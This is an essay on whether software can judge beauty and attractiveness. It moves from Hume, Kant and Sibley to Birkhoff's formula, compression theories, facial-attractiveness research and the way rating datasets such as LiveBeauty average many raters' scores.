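# Machine judgement of beauty and attractiveness: what can be formalised and what goes wrong

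## Judgements of taste and why they seemed to have no rules

Machine judgement of beauty is the use of software to rate how attractive a face is, or how beautiful a photograph or work of art is. The software usually learns from people's ratings of other images, and it outputs a category or a number. Companies that build image generators use these scores to choose training pictures, platforms can use them to rank people and posts, and phone apps sell users ratings of their own faces. Long before this software existed, philosophers argued that no rule can settle whether a thing is beautiful. If they were right, there should be things this software cannot do.

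A judgement of taste is a verdict that something is beautiful, ugly, elegant or attractive, reached by perceiving the thing rather than measuring it. Someone might find the face in a stranger's passport photograph attractive, or find Vermeer's *View of Delft* serene. Two people can agree on the distance between the stranger's eyes and on the pigments Vermeer used, and still disagree about the face and the painting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* takes two basic conditions for a judgement of taste from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant: it rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and, unlike "I like it", it claims to hold for other people too.

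Judgements of faces cause social harm that judgements of paintings do not, because people treat one another unequally according to how attractive they find each other, a practice called lookism. Lookism comes partly from the halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated virtues such as competence or honesty.

### Comparing a machine's scores with people's

Software can output a judgement in two forms. A classifier sorts each item into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "attractive" and "unattractive", usually with a probability attached. A numerical predictor outputs a number, such as 6.8 out of 10. Developers build both in much the same way. They collect images, ask people to label or rate them, and often average each image's ratings. A training procedure then adjusts the software's internal numbers in small steps until its outputs are close to the labels or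 ratings. Developers test the software afterwards on images left out of training, because it could do well on the training images by memorising them.

The usual measure of success is correlation, written r, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If x is the people's score for an image, y the machine's score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the images, then

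r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The top line grows when images that people place above their average also come out above the machine's average. At r = 1 the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line; at r = 0 no such trend exists. Since the formula subtracts each side's own average, a constant error vanishes from it. Suppose that three faces have mean ratings of 3, 5 and 7, and that three judges try to match them:

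| Judge | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | r | Same order as raters? | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two points to every score | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | yes | 2.0 |
| Gets the order right, the spacing wrong | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.92 | yes | 2.3 |
| Gives every face a 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | none | no | 1.3 |

The first judge's scores correlate perfectly but are all wrong. Rank agreement means putting items in the same order, as the first two judges do, and researchers measure it by correlating the items' ranks instead of their scores. Absolute agreement means giving the same scores. The third judge does best on this measure despite being unable to tell one face from another. Which kind matters depends on the use. A platform that sorts profiles needs only rank agreement, but an app that tells a woman her face is a 4 out of 10 needs the score to be right, and a high correlation doesn't show that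 it is.

### The case against rules

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that some judgements of beauty are mistaken. He thinks that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton is as plain a mistake as taking a molehill to be as high as Tenerife. He uses such clear cases against the view that nobody can be wrong about beauty. On that view, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people may feel a thousand different things about one object and all be right.

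Hume bases the standard of taste on experience rather than pure reasoning. The rules of art are general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages, and critics discover them through experience, as in any practical science. Hume illustrates their use with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Like the key, a rule of art vindicates a person's fine taste to people who cannot taste the difference, but that person's taste was just as fine without it.

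Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges. These judges need good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume treats whether someone has these qualities as a question of fact, open to argument like any other. An old complaint is that this is circular, because it defines good art by good judges and good judges by their liking for good art. Windsor (2023) replies in *Not Circular* that Hume has a way of identifying good art that does not depend on the judges. One candidate in Hume's essay is the admiration for Homer, which has lasted two thousand years through several changes of religion and language.

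If the rules of taste come from observing what pleases people, software can collect many such observations. But a mean rating records whoever took part, and Hume thought true judges rare even in the most polished ages. He also allowed for differences that are nobody's fault. For example, a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard decides between them. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further, arguing that the judges' joint verdict gets its authority from including these blameless differences, not from any convergence among them. On that reading, an average is close to the opposite of what Hume wanted, because averaging removes the differences.

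Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), gives experience far less authority. He argues that a person who calls a flower beautiful claims everyone's agreement, as if beauty were a property of the flower. Nobody makes that claim for its smell, which delights one person and gives another a headache. Yet nothing can force that agreement, neither other people's opinions nor rules. "A hundred voices" praising a building may make a doubter suspect his own eye, but they cannot convince him that he is wrong. If a poet shows that lines a listener dislikes obey every rule of the famous critics, the listener will sooner conclude that the rules are wrong than change his judgement. Similarly, a diner told that a dish is made entirely of his favourite ingredients still has to taste it to know whether he likes it.

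A principle of taste would be a premise of the form "whatever has property P is beautiful". Anyone who found P in a painting could then deduce that the painting is beautiful. Kant calls this absolutely impossible, because judging something beautiful consists in feeling pleasure in the thing itself, and no deduction can supply that pleasure. His argument rules out a universal formula for beauty, but the American mathematician George Birkhoff published one in 1933.

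Software that predicts ratings does not conflict with Kant's argument. Kant accepts that the reports of many observers can prove a matter of fact, and whether most viewers like a certain picture is a matter of fact. For him, "This tulip is beautiful" is a judgement of taste, while "All tulips are beautiful", when someone reaches it by comparing many verdicts, is a logical judgement, an ordinary generalisation about what pleases people. A predicted mean rating is also a generalisation. Unlike a predicted rating, a judgement of taste includes the claim that everyone ought to agree. That claim is not a forecast that everyone will agree, so an accurate forecast can neither confirm nor refute it. An app that turns "most raters would give this face a 4" into "this face is a 4" moves from a generalisation to a judgement of taste without an argument.

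Faces also fit Kant's account less well than flowers do. Kant holds that anyone judging whether a palace is beautiful should set aside any stake they have in its existence. He calls such a stake an interest, ties it to desire, and excludes it from judgements of taste. Ratings of attractiveness often partly reflect desire, so some of what a face scorer (a model that predicts the attractiveness rating people would give a face) learns to reproduce would not be taste in Kant's strict sense.

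Hume and Kant say little about particular features. The best text on these is *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), by the British philosopher Frank Sibley. It distinguishes two sorts of remark. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can confirm that a painting uses pale colours or has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes taste to see that the painting is delicate, balanced, serene or garish. These aesthetic features depend on the plain ones, as when a vase is delicate *because of* its curves and colouring. Sibley asks whether any set of plain features is ever enough to guarantee an aesthetic one.

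Many words have conditions that are enough to show that they apply. A shape with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. "Intelligent" has no fixed list of conditions, but skill at chess can count only in favour, and nobody could deny that a person known to have enough such abilities is intelligent. Fraud or duress can undo what an offer and its acceptance seemed to establish, but even "contract" has conditions that suffice when nothing of the kind is present. "Delicate" has no such conditions. However long a description of a vase is, listing its pale pink colour, slight curves, light mottling and so on, we still have to look to tell whether the vase is delicate. The features typical of delicacy, such as pale colour, slimness and lightness, are also typical of insipid or anaemic things, and the same colour that makes one picture delicate may ruin another.

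Sibley concedes some exceptions. Plain features can rule a word out. For example, a picture consisting of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on pale fawn cannot be garish. With glassware, it may be true that thinner glass is more delicate. Sibley also grants in a footnote that a full enough description of a face, with one eye rheumy, the other missing and a nose covered in warts, might by itself justify "ugly". Sibley calls such cases marginal, but it is of some interest that the last example is a face, and one at the extreme end of the scale.

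A later paper on Sibley's thesis, *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, goes further and argues that even comparisons between very similar works have no rational basis, because their aesthetic qualities share no common measure. If so, a single beauty scale for paintings measures nothing in the paintings, though it could still record something about the raters.

### Learning from examples

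People can apply a word correctly without being able to state a rule for it. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the general explanation in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he argued that people know more than they can tell. Tacit knowledge is knowing how to judge or do something without being able to state the rules one follows. His first example is that people can pick out an acquaintance's face among thousands of strangers but usually cannot say how. He adds that the police had begun to show witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could put together a likeness. The witness could show which pieces matched the face but still could not describe it in words. Polanyi's earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes apprentices who learn a craft by watching the master, picking up even rules that the master does not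 know.

Tacit knowledge used to be a good reason to expect computers to fail at such work, because a programmer had to write down every step. Machine learning removes that requirement. Like Polanyi's witnesses, raters who click on numbers show their judgement without explaining it, and the training procedure looks for settings that reproduce their ratings. In *Computational Beauty*, Spratt and Elgammal (2014) apply this to the art world, where people had more often assumed than questioned the authority of curators and connoisseurs. They argue that artificial intelligence now challenges abilities that had seemed impossible to put into words.

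Sibley's argument rules out a written checklist for beauty. It is harder to say whether it also rules out a system that learns from examples, and his text has passages that support each answer. He says people learn aesthetic words from samples, not from rules. But he denies that anyone can extract from those samples principles, "however complex", that would guide them reliably in new cases, and he denies that the obstacle is only complexity or a lack of names for shades and shapes. A trained network looks very much like the kind of principle he rules out, because it is a fixed calculation on pixel values, which can be read without taste.

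Sibley's thesis conflicts less with machine prediction than it seems to. He holds that aesthetic qualities depend on plain features, so closely that a slight change in one feature might make all the difference. If he is right, some relation connects the features to the quality, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. His thesis concerns what a person is entitled to conclude beyond question from a description. A network gives only an estimate, with an error rate, and the thesis doesn't rule out good estimates.

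Sibley imagines a man who works like an estimator. He has no sensitivity, and to hide this he observes shrewdly, generalises about what others call delicate, and frequently says the right thing. The first of Sibley's two objections is that the man can have no real confidence in his judgements, since a small change in the object may upset his calculations at any moment. This predicts how far induction will reach, and engineers can test it by altering a picture slightly so that people change their verdict, then checking whether a model's score changes to match. A man relying on a short list of generalisations would do badly, because it can't cover the many ways a particular colour interacts with a particular line. A model with millions of adjustable numbers can take in far more of these interactions, so the objection has lost much of its force, at least for images similar to those in the training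 set.

More data does not resolve the other complaint, that the man "has not seen, but guessed". In Sibley's account, children learn "lovely" when an adult supplies the word for the delight they already take in sunsets, dandelions and autumn woods. Without such natural responses, the teaching would fail. A face scorer also learns from examples, but it has people's ratings in place of a response of its own.

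Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, makes the strongest opposing claim, that deep learning systems pick up something real about beauty. The evidence comes from representations, the internal numerical codes into which a model turns its inputs. Models trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, represented aesthetic images more alike than unaesthetic ones. Rusnak concludes that beauty has a basis in physical and cultural reality, and that machines do more than parrot. The similarity between models does suggest that the pattern is not an accident of one set of ratings. It is weaker evidence that beauty is a feature of the world, because it may come from people, who photograph, copy and describe beautiful things in similar ways, and any large collection of pictures will reflect those habits. Rusnak, who gives human perception and creation a central part in shaping the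 representations, might accept much of this.

### Perceiving the object and giving reasons

The remaining part of the objection is that a machine passes on verdicts without perceiving the thing or having reasons. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the point about perception its best-known form in 1980, as the acquaintance principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), the principle is that a judgement of a thing's aesthetic value must come from the judge's own experience of it and, "except within very narrow limits", cannot be passed from one person to another. A student who has never seen *View of Delft* and calls it beautiful on a teacher's word is reporting the teacher's judgement. Software that learned to judge beauty from ratings seems to be in the same position with every image.

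Philosophers dispute the principle, and some doubt that any version of it is both true and worth stating. It also doesn't matter that a face scorer receives only a photograph. Tooming (2026), in *Layered Imaginative Acquaintance*, finds it highly plausible that someone can reach a warranted verdict on a painting from a reproduction, and the human raters of a face usually had only the photograph as well. The comparison with the student is also imperfect, because the student has no access to the painting, whereas the software processes the image it is scoring and can extrapolate from other people's verdicts to score a face that nobody has rated.

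Whether that counts as judging depends on what a judgement is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one camp takes aesthetic judgements to be beliefs, which leaves the question open. The other takes them to be states of appreciation, in which someone experiences a thing as worthy or valuable. On that view, a system that experiences nothing makes no judgements, however well its scores match. Better scores would not persuade anyone who holds the second view, so experiments cannot settle this part of the dispute.

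The demand for reasons matters more in practice. The philosopher Robert Hopkins proposes that nobody has a right to an aesthetic belief without grasping the aesthetic grounds for it. Philosophers call a claim given without supporting reasons pure testimony, and a bare score of 6.8 is a clear example. In Sibley's account, a critic points to a dark mass here and a line there, and tries different metaphors and gestures. If this works, the other person sees the quality and no longer has to take the critic's word for it. A teenager who gets only a score for her face has no such guidance about what to look at, so if she accepts the score, she has to take it on trust.

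People who assess machine taste risk setting the bar wherever machines happen to fail. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, discuss how people judge works made by AI, not how AI judges works, but their warning applies here too. Museums, art historians and critics shaped the standards people bring to art over time, often in reaction to new techniques that frightened people. Taste has long been defined negatively, as a sense for something nobody can quite name, and people now tend to define the human as the opposite of the algorithmic. By that definition a machine cannot have taste, so its failure teaches us nothing. Hullman and colleagues add that people often automate parts of their own creative work, and that nobody requires human artists to explain where their ideas came from. Many human raters could not justify their scores either. A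 fair objection to machine taste has to name something that good human judges do and the machine does not, such as changing a viewer's mind by pointing things out.

"Judge" can refer to three different abilities, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another. The first is predicting the average rating that a group would give a new face or painting. Nothing in Hume, Kant, Sibley or Polanyi rules out a machine doing this, and correlation on held-back images is a reasonable test. The second is predicting one person's rating. People only partly agree about beauty, so a model may follow the average closely and still be a poor guide to what a particular viewer will like. Testing this ability requires that viewer's own ratings. The third is judging well. For Hume this would mean siding with the good judges when the crowd is wrong, and a model trained only on the crowd's average has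 had little chance to learn that. Kant and Sibley would also want the judge to perceive the thing and feel something about it, which correlation does not measure.

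## Formulas for beauty

Sibley argued that no list of plain features could guarantee that a thing is delicate or beautiful. A formula can have the more modest aim of producing a number that tracks people's preferences, which researchers can check against ratings. In *Qu'est-ce qu'une belle photo* (2019), Henri Maître, a French specialist in image processing, distinguishes two approaches to an algorithm for beauty. The algebraic approach treats beauty as a property of the object that someone can write down. Machine learning tends instead to start from people's responses. The best-known work on the algebraic approach is George Birkhoff's.

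### Birkhoff's aesthetic measure

Birkhoff, who worked mainly on algebra and dynamical systems, became curious about the structure of melodies almost thirty years before he published *Aesthetic Measure* in 1933. As Douchová (2015) explains in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, he thought that looking or listening first costs an effort of attention, which grows with the object's complexity, C. A feeling of value, M, rewards the effort, and the viewer then realises that the object has some harmony or symmetry, its order, O. Hence

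M = O / C

so a more complicated object needs more order to earn the same value. Birkhoff applied the formula to vases, music and poetry, but he had to define O and C afresh for each narrow class of objects. For polygons he compared only shapes of similar size, ignored colour and material, and left out anything a shape might remind people of, including its uses.

The complexity of a polygon is the number of straight lines that contain all its edges. A six-pointed star has twelve edges, but they lie on six lines, so C = 6. Its order is a sum of points:

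O = V + E + R + HV − F

- V is 1 if the shape is symmetrical about a vertical axis, and 0 if it is not.
- E, for balance, is 1 if the shape looks stable, 0 if it is close to tipping and −1 if it looks as though it would fall.
- R rewards rotational symmetry. If a regular shape looks the same after a turn of 360°/q, R is q/2, up to a maximum of 3.
- HV is 2 if every edge is horizontal or vertical, 1 if the edges fit a grid more loosely, and 0 otherwise.
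- F is a penalty of up to 2 for displeasing features, such as an angle under 20° or corners that nearly touch.

| Shape | C | V | E | R | HV | F | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6/4 = 1.50 |
| Upright rectangle | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Equilateral triangle | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5/3 = 1.17 |
| Six-pointed star, point up | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

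The rectangle scores lower than the square only because it needs a half turn to look the same, while the square needs a quarter turn. No polygon can score higher than the square. The positive terms add up to at most 7, so a shape on five or more lines scores at most 7/5 = 1.4. The best triangle scores 1.17, and no four-line shape except the square scores above 1.25. Birkhoff stated this as a theorem but cautioned that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

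The arithmetic is exact, but Birkhoff chose the points. Nothing in geometry makes rotational symmetry worth up to three points and left-right symmetry only one, or sets the limit for a sharp angle at 20°. Psychologists started testing the measure in the 1930s by asking volunteers which shapes they preferred. According to Douchová, none of these experiments confirmed it, and people's preferences did not correlate with it. Harold McWhinnie, who reviewed the research in 1968, pointed out that the volunteers had reported what they liked, while Birkhoff wanted to measure formal properties alone. But if M need not follow anyone's preferences, it is hard to see what could count as evidence for it.

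Dividing by complexity looks like a mistake in its own right. In *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (2015), participants found polygons more attractive when they had more inward dents, even when the outline stayed the same length. Partial symmetry also made shapes more attractive, so order does seem to matter. The French information theorist Abraham Moles multiplied Birkhoff's two quantities instead, so that complexity raises the score. But no single function of O and C fits the evidence on three other kinds of object. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* reviews studies in which people liked house façades best at middling complexity, liked snowflakes more the more complex they were, and liked solid objects least at middling complexity.

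### Beauty as a short description

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber ties beauty to how much an observer has to store to remember a thing. L(x | K) is the number of bits (zeros and ones) that an observer with knowledge K needs to encode x. Among things the observer regards as comparable, such as faces or proofs of one theorem, the most beautiful is the one with the smallest L(x | K). Someone who has seen many faces can store a typical face once and then record only how each new face differs from it, so a face close to the typical one needs few bits. Schmidhuber gives no separate points for symmetry or balance, but a symmetrical face also needs few bits because one half nearly determines the other.

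The K in the formula makes beauty relative to the observer. Listeners who know the principles of Schönberg's twelve-tone music hear regularities in it that others miss, so the same piece has a shorter description for them. Schmidhuber gives the same explanation for why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day. Two people with different histories could rank the same two faces in opposite orders, and under the theory neither would be mistaken. Software therefore cannot calculate L from the image alone, because it also needs K, which includes everything a person has learned to recognise.

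No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces given data, so K, the length of that program, can't be computed in general. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether each of those will ever finish running. Practical compression software can use only the regularities it detects. A statistical compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a very short program can generate them all. Schmidhuber avoids part of this difficulty by using the observer's own method of encoding instead of the ideal one, but someone still has to find out what that method is.

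Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest, which answers the objection that a preference for short descriptions alone seems to favour blank walls. He defines interest as the rate at which the description gets shorter as the observer learns. A permanently dark room is boring because nothing remains to learn, and so is a screen of random noise, because nothing can be learned from it. His account therefore doesn't require an ideal balance of order and complexity. The distinction might also explain why the studies of complexity disagree, since a snowflake and a house façade leave viewers with different amounts to discover.

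His evidence is mostly illustration, including a woman's face that he drew from a simple geometrical pattern and that some people considered beautiful. A later paper, *Universal Beauty of Abstract Artwork Predicted by Artificial Neural Network Models*, gives indirect support. Paintings that caused less activity in the middle layers of an image-recognition network received higher beauty ratings, and the researchers took low activity to mean that a painting needs little processing. But average activity in a network is not a description length, and the network does not have any particular viewer's history.

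### Symmetry, averageness and the golden ratio

Schmidhuber's theory predicts that average and symmetrical faces should be attractive, and psychologists have studied both properties at length. Some think they advertise a strong immune system, while others think such faces are easier for the brain to process. In *Further evidence that averageness and femininity...*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the two properties together on unretouched photographs of 50 white men and 50 white women. Four hundred heterosexual men and women each rated either the men's or the women's faces from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7.

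The researchers marked 132 points on each face. To measure asymmetry, they flipped the pattern of points left to right and calculated how far it was from the original. They measured averageness by how close a face was to the average shape for its sex. For femininity, they drew a line from the average male shape to the average female shape and located each face along it. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much the rating changed with each measure while the others stayed fixed. The table gives the change for one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical face is from the average on that measure.

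| Measure | Change in rating (7-point scale) | Rough share of variance in individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averageness, all faces | +0.26 | 3% |
| Femininity, women's faces | +0.54 | 13% |
| Masculinity, men's faces | −0.01 (not significant) | 0% |
| Symmetry, all faces | +0.09 (not significant) | 0.4% |

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how spread out the ratings are. The last column gives the approximate share of it that each measure accounts for, calculated from the published figures by dividing the square of each change by the variance of all the ratings (about 2.2). The measures would account for a larger share of the variance in the faces' mean ratings, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between raters. Lee and colleagues call the effects of averageness and femininity "quite weak".

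Averageness has the best record of the measures. Lee and colleagues compare their study with four earlier ones, which used Japanese, Vietnamese and ethnically mixed sets of faces, and averageness predicted attractiveness in all four.

The evidence for symmetry is weaker. *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures* cites a meta-analysis by Rhodes and Simmons that found a moderate effect, but its own raters showed no preference for symmetrical faces of either sex. Part of the difference comes from method. Researchers often used software to make a face more symmetrical and asked which version people preferred. Such experiments show that people *can* use symmetry, but people may hardly use it when judging natural faces, which differ in many ways at once. Symmetrical faces also tend to be more average, so in a study that measures only symmetry, the effect of averageness can look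 like an effect of symmetry. *Congruence in European and Asian perception of Vietnamese facial attractiveness...* also raises the possibility that journals inflated the effect by publishing positive results more readily.

The golden ratio is the most famous of the proposed formulas and has the least support. Two lengths a and b, with a the longer, are in the golden ratio when (a + b)/a = a/b, which makes a/b equal to (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. Beautiful faces are said to show this ratio, for example between length and width. An app that sells facial measurements needs an ideal to measure against, and a single fixed number is convenient. But the 132 points that Lee and colleagues used define 8,646 distances and about 37 million pairs of distances, so anyone can find pairs with a ratio close to 1.618 in any face, attractive or not. A fair test would have to name the lengths in advance and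 show that ratings fall as their ratio moves away from 1.618 in either direction. Lee and colleagues do not include the golden ratio in their list of the properties that researchers have mainly studied. It also fits badly with the evidence for averageness. Typical proportions vary between populations, so if people prefer typical faces, the preferred ratio should vary too, and could equal 1.618 only by coincidence.

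Simple shape measures leave out much that people respond to. *Data-driven mathematical model of East-Asian facial attractiveness* used Japanese observers' ratings of computer-generated faces to find features that varied with the ratings. Bigger eyes, smaller noses and brighter skin were all associated with higher ratings. Such a model describes a preference without showing that the preference is a good one.

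### A weighted sum for paintings

Researchers can also fix a formula's form in advance and learn its numbers from ratings. Kiyohito Iigaya and other researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) did this for paintings in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021. Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* reports that the study had more than 1,500 volunteers. In the first version, *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration...* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2020), 1,359 people online each rated about 60 paintings on a four-point scale of liking, and seven people in a laboratory each rated all 1,001. The paintings included impressionist, cubist and abstract works and colour fields, which are large areas of plain colour.

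The researchers described every painting by numbers of two sorts. Software computed low-level features, such as contrast in hue and brightness, blur, and the size of the largest segment. High-level features needed human judgement, so 13 people with experience of art rated whether each picture was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, and cold or hot, and whether its mood was positive or negative. A selection procedure discarded features that added no useful information and kept nine low-level and four high-level ones. The prediction is then

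liking = constant + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₃f₁₃

where each f is a feature of the painting and each w a weight, which says how strongly that feature raises or lowers liking. The features of a painting are the same for everybody, but each person can have different weights.

This weighted sum explained about 20% of the variance in people's ratings of paintings left out of the fitting, a correlation of about 0.45. Caltech's announcement that a program can "accurately predict" which paintings a person will like seems overstated, since about 80% of the variance was left unexplained. But weights fitted to one group of people predicted the ratings of others, so the model had picked up shared preferences. It also predicted differences within each genre, so it captured more than people's preference for impressionism over cubism. Another 382 volunteers rated 716 photographs. With low-level features alone,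 weights learned from paintings predicted ratings of photographs, and vice versa.

Iigaya and colleagues then took a neural network that had learned to recognise objects and retrained only its last three layers on average liking scores, without supplying any of the 13 features. It did about as well, explaining roughly 16% of the variance. The researchers could also decode their features from the network's internal activity, with colour measures clearest in its early layers and concreteness clearer in the later ones. In a follow-up, *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023), six people each rated 1,000 paintings in a brain scanner. The weighted sum again predicted their ratings, and visual areas of the brain showed a similar progression from low-level to high-level features. The sum is therefore a plausible outline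 of how people form their preferences, though brain activity that correlates with a feature does not prove that the brain adds features up in this way.

In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary published with the paper, Zhang and Kreiman call the network a breakthrough in understanding how people might make aesthetic judgements, but they claim only that features of the image *partially* explain preference. They also stress that the network had to learn from examples that people had rated, and they imagine a future model that develops preferences through ordinary visual experience, "playing with toys and watching Disney movies". The weighted sum depends on people both to supply the ratings and to judge high-level features, such as whether a picture is dynamic. It may be possible to do without people for the high-level judgements, because low-level features alone predicted much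 of them.

The features best capture broad likings that large groups share. When the researchers sorted the online volunteers by their weights, 78% fell into a group that mainly liked recognisable scenes, 15% preferred abstract art and colour fields, and 7% preferred dynamic pictures such as cubist ones. Even these likings do not give a general formula, because the weights depend on what people are looking at. In *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences*, more saturated colour made faces more appealing but had no such effect on fractal images or snacks. John O'Doherty, the psychologist who led the Caltech laboratory, suggests that the part of taste the model missed may depend on what a painting means to someone and on that person's past. He says that learning it would take a more detailed study of each individual, and the results might not apply to anyone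 else.

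## How many people's ratings become one number

If O'Doherty is right, the Caltech model missed the part of taste that comes from each person's own past. Most developers discard that part before training begins, because they train their models on each image's mean rating, the average of its raters' scores (also called the mean opinion score). Face scorers are trained on these averages, and so are many aesthetic predictors, which estimate how beautiful people would find a photograph or picture. To get an average, developers choose the images, the raters and the scale, drop unreliable raters, and average the remaining scores.

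### Building LiveBeauty

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Attractiveness Prediction in Live Streaming*, took all five steps to build LiveBeauty, a set of 10,000 faces from a live-streaming platform, each with a mean rating. The researchers, from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, expect platforms to use attractiveness scores to retouch faces and recommend broadcasts.

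They started with the replays that had the most page views in March 2024 and saved one frame an hour from the first three hours of each broadcast. Software discarded small, blurred or sharply turned faces and repeat appearances by the same person, and people then removed virtual characters and odd expressions. A score of 3 out of 5 therefore places a streamer in the middle of a group of popular broadcasters who knew they were on camera, and that streamer could be well above the middle of the general population. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, also found that raters agreed more when the faces were more diverse.

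The LiveBeauty panel had 20 members, 14 women and 6 men, a ratio that Li and colleagues copied from the platform's customers. This suits a company that wants to know what its customers like, but anyone who reuses the scores elsewhere is relying on those customers' taste, as far as 20 people can represent it. In *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) concluded that people in different cultures do not find the same faces beautiful. A panel's background can matter even within one city. In *Once More*, the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp (2006) reports asking Asian, Black and white people in Münster, Germany, to rate faces from all three groups on a seven-point scale. Raters gave faces of their own group 3.5 on average and other faces 3.3. Adding more raters from one group would not cancel this small difference,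 because they would tend to lean the same way.

Li and colleagues also list the earlier public datasets, including two that researchers often use to test face scorers:

| Dataset | Year | Faces | Raters | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 2018 | 5,500, several ethnic groups | 60 | 1 to 5 |
| MEBeauty | 2022 | 2,550, several ethnic groups | 300 | 1 to 10 |
| LiveBeauty | 2024 | 10,000, all Asian | 20 | 1 to 5 |

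MEBeauty depends least on any single rater. But the list doesn't include the raters' ages or home countries, and a large panel can still be narrow. Three hundred students from one university would produce a steadier average than 20 people of all ages, but it would reflect only students' taste.

Each LiveBeauty rater practised on 50 extra faces, then saw every face for ten seconds on a phone screen and scored it from 1 to 5. Rating all 10,000 faces took 200 sessions, and raters could do no more than five a day, so the task lasted at least 40 days. The choice of scale also affects the result. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not, and a 3 out of 5 in SCUT-FBP5500 may not correspond to any particular score out of 10 in MEBeauty. An earlier version of *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reported that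 people agree more when they answer yes or no than when they use a longer scale. A developer can therefore raise the measured agreement by switching to a yes-or-no question, even if people's preferences stay the same.

After these steps, Li and colleagues had 200,000 scores. To find unreliable raters, they set a limit of 0.75 on each rater's rank correlation, presumably with the panel's average, and rejected anyone below it. They also rejected anyone with outlying scores on more than 2% of the faces. All 20 raters passed. The last step is simple arithmetic. If r₁, r₂ and so on up to r₂₀ are the scores for one face, then

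mean rating = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₀) / 20

A face that every rater scores 3 has the same mean rating as a face that gets ten 1s and ten 5s, although no rater thought the second face was average. In *Assessment of Beauty with subjectivity*, Maître criticises algorithms that assess photographs for treating beauty as a property of the image, regardless of who is looking at it.

### Dropping raters who disagree

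A screening rule like LiveBeauty's makes sense because someone who taps at random, misreads the scale or loses interest after 5,000 faces adds noise to every mean rating. Developers who pay strangers to rate images online need screening even more, because they cannot watch the raters work. It is also reasonable to say that a panel exists to measure a common view, so a rater far from that view contributes little.

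But correlation with the group cannot distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual taste. Suppose a woman prefers strong noses and heavy eyebrows, and would give the same faces the same scores next week. The rule rejects her along with someone who taps at random. The remaining raters then agree more closely, which looks like evidence of shared taste even though the rule produced part of that agreement. This did not happen in LiveBeauty, where all 20 raters passed, but the same rule could remove many people from a more varied panel.

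Checking whether raters agree with themselves avoids the problem. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, used data in which people had rated some images twice. They excluded anyone whose two sets of ratings correlated below 0.5 and anyone who gave every image the same score. This rule would keep the woman and exclude the person who tapped at random. Li and colleagues could not have applied it because their raters scored each face only once.

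### Shared and private taste

People's stable preferences combine shared taste, on which people agree, and private taste, which is peculiar to each person. Hönekopp argued that psychologists had overestimated shared taste because they relied on how reliable average scores were, meaning the correlation to expect between one panel's averages and those of a second panel of the same size. Researchers usually found very high reliability and took it as proof that people agree about looks, but large panels produce reliable averages even when their members barely agree. Hönekopp calculated that the average of 80 raters would have a reliability of 0.90 even if their individual scores correlated with one another at only 0.10.

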